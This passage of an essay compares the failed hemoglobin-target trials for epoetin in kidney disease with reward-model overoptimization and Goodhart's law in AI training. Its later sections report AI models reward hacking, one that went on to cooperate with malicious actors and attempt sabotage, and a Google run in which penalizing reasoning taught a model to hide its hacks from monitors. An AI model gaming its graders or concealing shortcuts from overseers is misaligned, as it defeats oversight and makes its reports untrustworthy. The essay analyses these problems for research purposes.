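Skali and colleagues tested this explanation on the strokes in TREAT. They matched each of the 101 darbepoetin patients who had a stroke with ten similar darbepoetin patients who did not, and compared their last measurements from the 90 days before the stroke (or the equivalent period). The measurements were nearly identical: median hemoglobin was 12.3 g/dL in patients who had strokes and 12.5 in those who did not, blood pressure was 135/72 and 134/72, and platelet counts did not differ significantly. Comparing peak values, averages or recent changes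 led to the same conclusion. The timing did not fit the explanation either, because hemoglobin rose early in the trial and the excess strokes came late.

This is weaker evidence against the hemoglobin explanation than it may seem. All the patients in the comparison had the same target of 13 g/dL, so if that target raised everyone's risk, those who had strokes would look much like those who did not. Achieved hemoglobin is also confounded, as described above, so the better health of the patients who reached a high level could hide any harm it did. Skali and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have masked a rise in blood pressure by prescribing more medication for it, and that nobody measured how readily platelets clumped together.

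The evidence for clotting is more direct because it comes from comparing randomized groups. In TREAT, 2.0 percent of darbepoetin patients had clots in veins, compared with 1.1 percent of placebo patients, and 8.9 percent had blockages in arteries, compared with 7.1 percent. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, clots in the dialysis access were more common with the higher target. Bárány suggested that a blocked access could lead to hospital stays, operations, infections and inadequate dialysis, and eventually to death. Higher platelet counts do not seem to explain the clotting, since average counts did not rise in the high-target groups of the Normal Hematocrit Trial, CHOIR or CREATE.

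Clotting is unlikely to explain all the harm. Strokes caused by bleeding also rose in TREAT, from 7 to 14, although those numbers are small. Since patients with higher targets had higher hemoglobin and also received more of the drug, either could have caused the clots.

### High doses of the drug

CHOIR patients with the high target received nearly twice as much epoetin as the others, so the dose was an obvious possible cause of the harm. Szczech and colleagues examined doses and achieved hemoglobin at four and nine months. Patients on high doses had significantly more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, even after adjustment for other differences. But the researchers found no evidence that the higher target caused harm through the higher dose.

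McCullough, Barnhart and colleagues (2013), in *Cardiovascular toxicity of epoetin-alfa in patients with chronic kidney disease*, reached a different conclusion from the same trial. They followed 1,244 patients who had reached four months without an event. Average weekly doses ranged from 133 to 19,106 units. The patients at lowest risk had mid-range hemoglobin (11.5 to 12.7 g/dL) and weekly doses below 5,164 units. Compared with them, patients on more than 10,095 units a week had 2.5 to 3.6 times the rate of events, regardless of the hemoglobin level they reached. After adjustment, each additional 1,000 units a week was associated with a 6.7 percent higher rate.

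Taken at face value, that last figure could explain the whole result of CHOIR. The two groups differed by about 4,900 units a week, and 1.067 to the power of 4.9 is about 1.37, close to the trial's hazard ratio of 1.34. McCullough and colleagues inferred that epoetin is toxic to the heart and blood vessels.

Nobody randomized the dose. Doctors gave higher doses to patients who responded poorly, and those patients were sicker. In the invented example, the patients on the highest doses die three times as often as the well patients in their group, mostly because they are inflamed. McCullough and colleagues adjusted for albumin, age, earlier heart failure and several other factors but list no direct measure of inflammation. Their estimate probably mixes an effect of the drug with an effect of being ill, in unknown proportions.

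Findings from TREAT also make it hard to blame the dose for the strokes. The median dose was 150 micrograms a month both in patients who had strokes and in those who did not. Solomon and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients whose hemoglobin responded poorly at first, despite rising doses, had a higher risk of death or cardiovascular events. If large doses caused strokes, these patients should also have had more strokes, but Skali and colleagues reported that they did not. Their higher death rate could be due to the drug, the illness that made them respond poorly, or both.

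The best evidence of direct toxicity comes from a German trial that Skali and colleagues cite. Investigators gave epoetin to patients who had just had a stroke, and more of the treated patients died. These patients had received only three doses over 48 hours, which leaves little time for the marrow to produce new red cells. Because investigators assigned the drug at random, confounding by indication is not a concern. The finding may not apply to patients with kidney disease, who take the drug for years and usually have not just had a stroke.

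### Treating a cause of the anemia

Perhaps the trials failed because doctors raised the hemoglobin of sick patients without treating what had lowered it. For example, extra epoetin can raise an inflamed patient's hemoglobin from 10.5 to 11.5 g/dL, but it does not treat the inflammation.

The British PIVOTAL trial comes closest to testing this idea. It compared two ways of giving intravenous iron to hemodialysis patients who were already taking ESAs. Patients in the proactive group received 400 mg a month unless their iron was already high. The limits were 700 ng/mL for ferritin, which reflects stored iron, and 40 percent for transferrin saturation, which reflects iron in circulation. Patients in the reactive group received up to 400 mg a month, but only when their ferritin fell below 200 ng/mL or their saturation fell below 20 percent.

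Babitt and colleagues report that the proactive group had a moderately lower risk of death and major cardiovascular events. These patients also needed fewer transfusions and less ESA, and they did not have more infections. Iron had been another possible cause of harm in the Normal Hematocrit Trial because, according to Bárány, patients who received more intravenous iron died more often. PIVOTAL makes that explanation less likely, at least for doses within PIVOTAL's limits.

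So replacing missing iron helped patients in a way that raising the ESA dose had not, but it is still unclear why. The extra iron may have helped directly, since the body uses iron to produce energy as well as hemoglobin, and in several trials iron improved the condition of heart failure patients whether or not they were anemic. Or patients may have benefited from taking less ESA, which would support the dose explanation. Babitt and colleagues think either or both of these explanations could be right. PIVOTAL tested a treatment for iron deficiency only, so it provides no evidence about treating inflammation, another cause of anemia.

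The result also does not mean that more iron is always better. Jalal, Bansal and colleagues note in *KDOQI US Commentary on the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline* that median ferritin among US dialysis patients was 718 ng/mL between 2009 and 2015, above the level at which PIVOTAL's investigators withheld iron. An observational study of Medicare patients suggests that more intensive iron treatment may lead to more infections and deaths, though it may be confounded in the same ways as the hemoglobin studies.

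### Raising hemoglobin with a different drug

A newer class of anemia pills, the HIF-PHIs, offers another way to separate the effects of hemoglobin from those of the drug that raises it. The pills slow the breakdown of hypoxia-inducible factors (HIFs), the proteins that help cells respond to a shortage of oxygen, and the body then makes more of its own erythropoietin. If the harm came only from injecting large amounts of an ESA, patients who reached the same hemoglobin on a HIF-PHI should do better than those on an ESA.

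So far, HIF-PHI pills have not brought better health than ESAs. In randomized comparisons, they raised hemoglobin about as much as ESAs did. Taken together, the trials suggest that HIF-PHIs are noninferior to ESAs for the most serious outcomes, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. But in some studies, patients on certain HIF-PHIs had more major cardiovascular events than patients on ESAs, particularly among those not on dialysis. ESAs remain the first choice for both KDIGO, in its guideline, and Jalal and colleagues, largely because doctors know much more about their long-term risks.

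This counts against the simplest version of the dose explanation, but it does not prove that higher hemoglobin caused the harm. HIFs control many other genes, so the pills may have harmful effects of their own. Because these trials compared two drugs at similar hemoglobin levels, they cannot show what would have happened at a lower level.

A few studies suggest that patients with inflammation need smaller dose increases on HIF-PHIs than on ESAs. If further research confirms this, researchers might be able to raise hemoglobin without very high doses in the patients who respond worst to ESAs. Very few studies have looked at these patients, and none has meaningfully examined whether they live longer or feel better.

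### Whether anemia itself does harm

The case for higher targets assumed that anemia causes heart disease and early death. KDIGO treats that as an open question in its 2026 guideline. In randomized trials, ESAs have shown no benefit beyond fewer transfusions and a modest gain in quality of life. Babitt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether this is because anemia does not contribute to the other bad outcomes that accompany it, or because the harms of ESAs outweigh the benefit of correcting it.

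If anemia is mainly a sign of illness, no method of raising hemoglobin will protect the heart, and doctors should concentrate on the illness. If anemia itself damages the heart, a safer way of correcting it could still be valuable. The trials of hemoglobin targets cannot show which is true, because investigators reached the higher levels by giving more of the drug, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

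## How well the case fits the problem in AI

AI developers want helpful and accurate answers, but they train their systems to raise a score, much as kidney doctors aimed for a hemoglobin level. People can judge whether an answer is good, but careful judging is slow and expensive, and training needs a great many judgments. Developers therefore collect a limited number and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is the proxy. OpenAI described this practice around the time of its GPT-3 models and warned against optimizing such a proxy too much.

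Reward models make mistakes. Training favors answers that score well, even if they do so only because of a mistake, so harder training can produce more of those answers. Alignment researchers call this overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy past the point where improving it further helps the real goal.

### An experiment with reward models

To observe overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and human judgments cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the human judges with a large reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the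 gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas described the gold score R well:

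- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how fast that improvement diminishes. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

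Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving far from the original model worked much like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The simulation left out the problem that human judges can prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

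In a later study of real training, Anthropic researchers gave a language model knowledge of ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's own coding tasks (Hubinger, 2025). The model learned to exploit flaws in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, cooperating with malicious actors and attempting sabotage. Cheating may have become less common since then. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

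### The four types of Goodhart effect

The hemoglobin trials do not seem to be a usual example in alignment research, so the comparison with AI relies on medical writing about surrogate endpoints, where the trials are better known, and on general work about Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate their types of Goodhart effect with windmills, school tests and a bounty on cobras, and Gao and colleagues use the length of answers. In the medical literature, Svensson (2009), *A collection of misleading surrogate end points*, lists erythropoietin among 16 examples of treatments that improved a surrogate and worsened an outcome. Another example is a pair of drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but more than doubled patients' risk of dying. Svensson included only cases with proven harm, so the list cannot show how often surrogates mislead.

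Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart's law, and causal Goodhart fits the hemoglobin case best. It occurs when someone acts on a proxy and the action breaks the proxy's link with the goal. In the variant they call metric manipulation, the person changes only the proxy, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. Giving extra epoetin to an inflamed patient comes close to this, because the patient's hemoglobin rises but the inflammation remains.

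Gao and colleagues describe a similar mistake in language models. Suppose that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to favor length, and training against it will produce longer answers that contain no more information. In this example, length corresponds to hemoglobin and informativeness to the patient's underlying health.

The causal reading depends on low hemoglobin being mainly a sign of illness, which the trials did not settle. Also, a case counts as a Goodhart effect only if the statistical link between proxy and goal breaks, and that link largely held within each trial group. Hemoglobin remained useful for telling healthier patients from sicker ones, although it was a poor guide to how much drug to give.

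The evidence is mixed on whether this case is an example of extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimization pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Doctors extended a pattern seen mostly below 12 g/dL to hemoglobin levels of 13 or 14, where thicker blood could have changed the relationship. If the relationship had reversed in that range, patients who reached it should have done worse than others in their group, but in general they did not. However, one analysis of CHOIR found the lowest risk at intermediate hemoglobin levels.

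Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason their gold score fell. As training went on, the answers became less like those the reward model had learned from. A proxy failed in both the reward-model experiment and the hemoglobin trials, but probably for different reasons.

Regressional Goodhart explains less of the hemoglobin case. Any imperfect proxy contains some noise, so people who pick the highest values tend to pick ones that noise has inflated. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which the proxy is the true value X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. For each one-point gain in the proxy, the true value rises on average by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average in true value. Because the true value still rises with the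 proxy, only more slowly, this kind of noise could explain why the benefit was smaller than doctors expected, but not why strokes increased.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Dialysis centers come closest, but Medicare paid them according to how much of the drug they gave, so they had little reason to make a patient's hemoglobin look higher than it was. The payment rules fit this category better if the measure is the dose. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when people respond to an incentive by raising a measure in ways its designers did not intend, as in the story of colonial Indians who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Paying by the unit may have had a mild effect of this kind on doses, although many doctors also believed that higher doses helped.

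### Harm from the drug itself

If epoetin is toxic, some of the harm was a side effect of the drug doctors used to raise the proxy. None of the four types describes this well. Metric manipulation is the closest match, but it covers only cases where changing the proxy affects nothing else. Causal Goodhart in the broad sense could include side effects, because the doctors' action caused them, but that label would not explain how the harm came about.

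A model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comes closer. Neth examines it in detail in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, several features of the world matter, but the proxy counts only some of them, and improving any feature uses up limited resources. Someone who maximizes the proxy will therefore keep giving up the features it leaves out until they are as low as they can go.

In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximizing it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts from x = 3 and y = 3, with a true value of 6, but a slight gain for someone who starts from x = 2 and y = 2, with a true value of 4, so leaving a feature out of the proxy does not guarantee harm.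 Neth uses such cases to argue that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions do not fully explain when proxies fail.

In the medical case, the target counts one feature, hemoglobin, and leaves out others, such as freedom from clots and strokes. A doctor who sets the dose by hemoglobin alone will keep raising the dose even if the risk of a clot is rising too. The starting point matters here as well, since a patient at 8 g/dL has more to gain from the drug than a patient at 11, at least in transfusions avoided.

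The match is still loose. The trade-off comes from scarce resources in the model, but in the clinic it would come from the drug's toxicity. Doctors also stopped far short of maximizing hemoglobin and monitored other measures, such as blood pressure. If the higher hemoglobin itself caused the clots, the harm came from the proxy, not from a side effect of the drug.

### Choosing high scorers and raising a score

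Several mathematical treatments of Goodhart's law start from the equation M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is a random error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask whether M and G are still correlated among the options with the highest M.

How well a measure tracks its goal under strict selection depends on how common extreme errors are. If the goal and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the correlation fades very slowly. If very large errors are much more common, as under a power law, the highest scores may come mostly from error, and the correlation can turn negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. For errors with thick tails, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal may not justify selecting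 more narrowly than roughly the top half. Safely picking the top 1 percent could require a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for higher M still raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation fades. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, so selecting for higher M drives the goal toward its minimum.

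All of this describes choosing among options whose true value is already fixed. Best-of-n sampling works that way, because the answers already exist when the researchers pick one. The medical equivalent would be a doctor picking the patients with the highest hemoglobin from a clinic's records. Those patients would be healthier than average, but the doctor would not have changed anyone's hemoglobin.

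The doctors in the trials changed their patients' hemoglobin rather than selecting patients who already had high levels. In the notation of causal inference, selection models concern E[G | M ≥ m], the average value of the goal among those whose measure is at least m. The hemoglobin trials come closer to measuring E[G | do(M = m)], the average value of the goal after someone sets the measure to m. If hemoglobin is only a sign of health, and the drug has no other effects, this average is the same for every m, however closely hemoglobin and health were correlated beforehand. The size and distribution of the errors make no difference. Selection models therefore cannot explain why the higher targets failed.

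They may suit AI training better. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, much as a drug changes a patient, but the reward model still scores each answer only on its content. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

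### Whether benefit turned into harm

In the reward-model experiment, the gold score rose before it fell. The hemoglobin trials show only parts of such a curve. Each of the four large trials compared two strategies, which is too few to locate a peak.

Patients with higher targets needed fewer transfusions, by a wide margin in TREAT, which gives some support for the rising part of the curve. But transfusions are a different outcome from the strokes and deaths that would make up the falling part. To combine them in a single curve, someone would have to decide how many avoided transfusions are worth one stroke. Gao and colleagues did not face this problem, since the gold model gave every answer a single score.

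No randomized trial has shown the rising part of the curve for survival alone. The closest evidence is the 2026 analysis of UK dialysis records, in which the estimated death rate was lowest with the middle of three targets. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, but the estimates were so uncertain that the true curve could be flat. To trace the whole curve, a trial would have to assign patients to several targets, probably with thousands of patients at each.

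### Differences between the clinic and AI training

The hemoglobin test was accurate, and doctors were not trying to manipulate its results. They were wrong about what raising hemoglobin would do. By contrast, a reward model can score an answer wrongly, and training tends to find such errors even if nobody intends it to. More capable systems might also exploit errors deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

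Doctors also raised hemoglobin only modestly. In CHOIR, the high group's average hemoglobin was only about 1.3 g/dL above the low group's target. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, went as far as picking the best of 60,000 answers. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart effects especially important in AI because AI can optimize so much harder. The hemoglobin case is weak evidence for that concern, but better evidence that a mistake about cause and effect can make a proxy fail under fairly light optimization.

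Kidney researchers could count deaths and strokes and compare patients with a control group. AI developers often lack an equally clear outcome. Gao and colleagues had one only because they defined the gold score as the truth. For many real tasks, people may not notice that an answer is wrong. But developers can train the same model several times under different conditions, which is usually much faster than following hundreds of patients for years. Where they can check the results reliably, they should be able to detect a failing proxy much sooner than kidney doctors did.

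### Penalizing a model's reasoning

A recent case at Google resembles the hemoglobin story more closely than the reward-model experiment does. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

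The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

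Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning were a sign of hacking, just as low hemoglobin is often a sign of illness. In both cases, people changed the sign without removing its cause. But hemoglobin still predicted which patients in a trial group would do better, whereas the model's reasoning became a less reliable warning of hacking. In that respect, the Google case better illustrates how a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

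In a similar Google run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison does not show whether the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as training continued. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.
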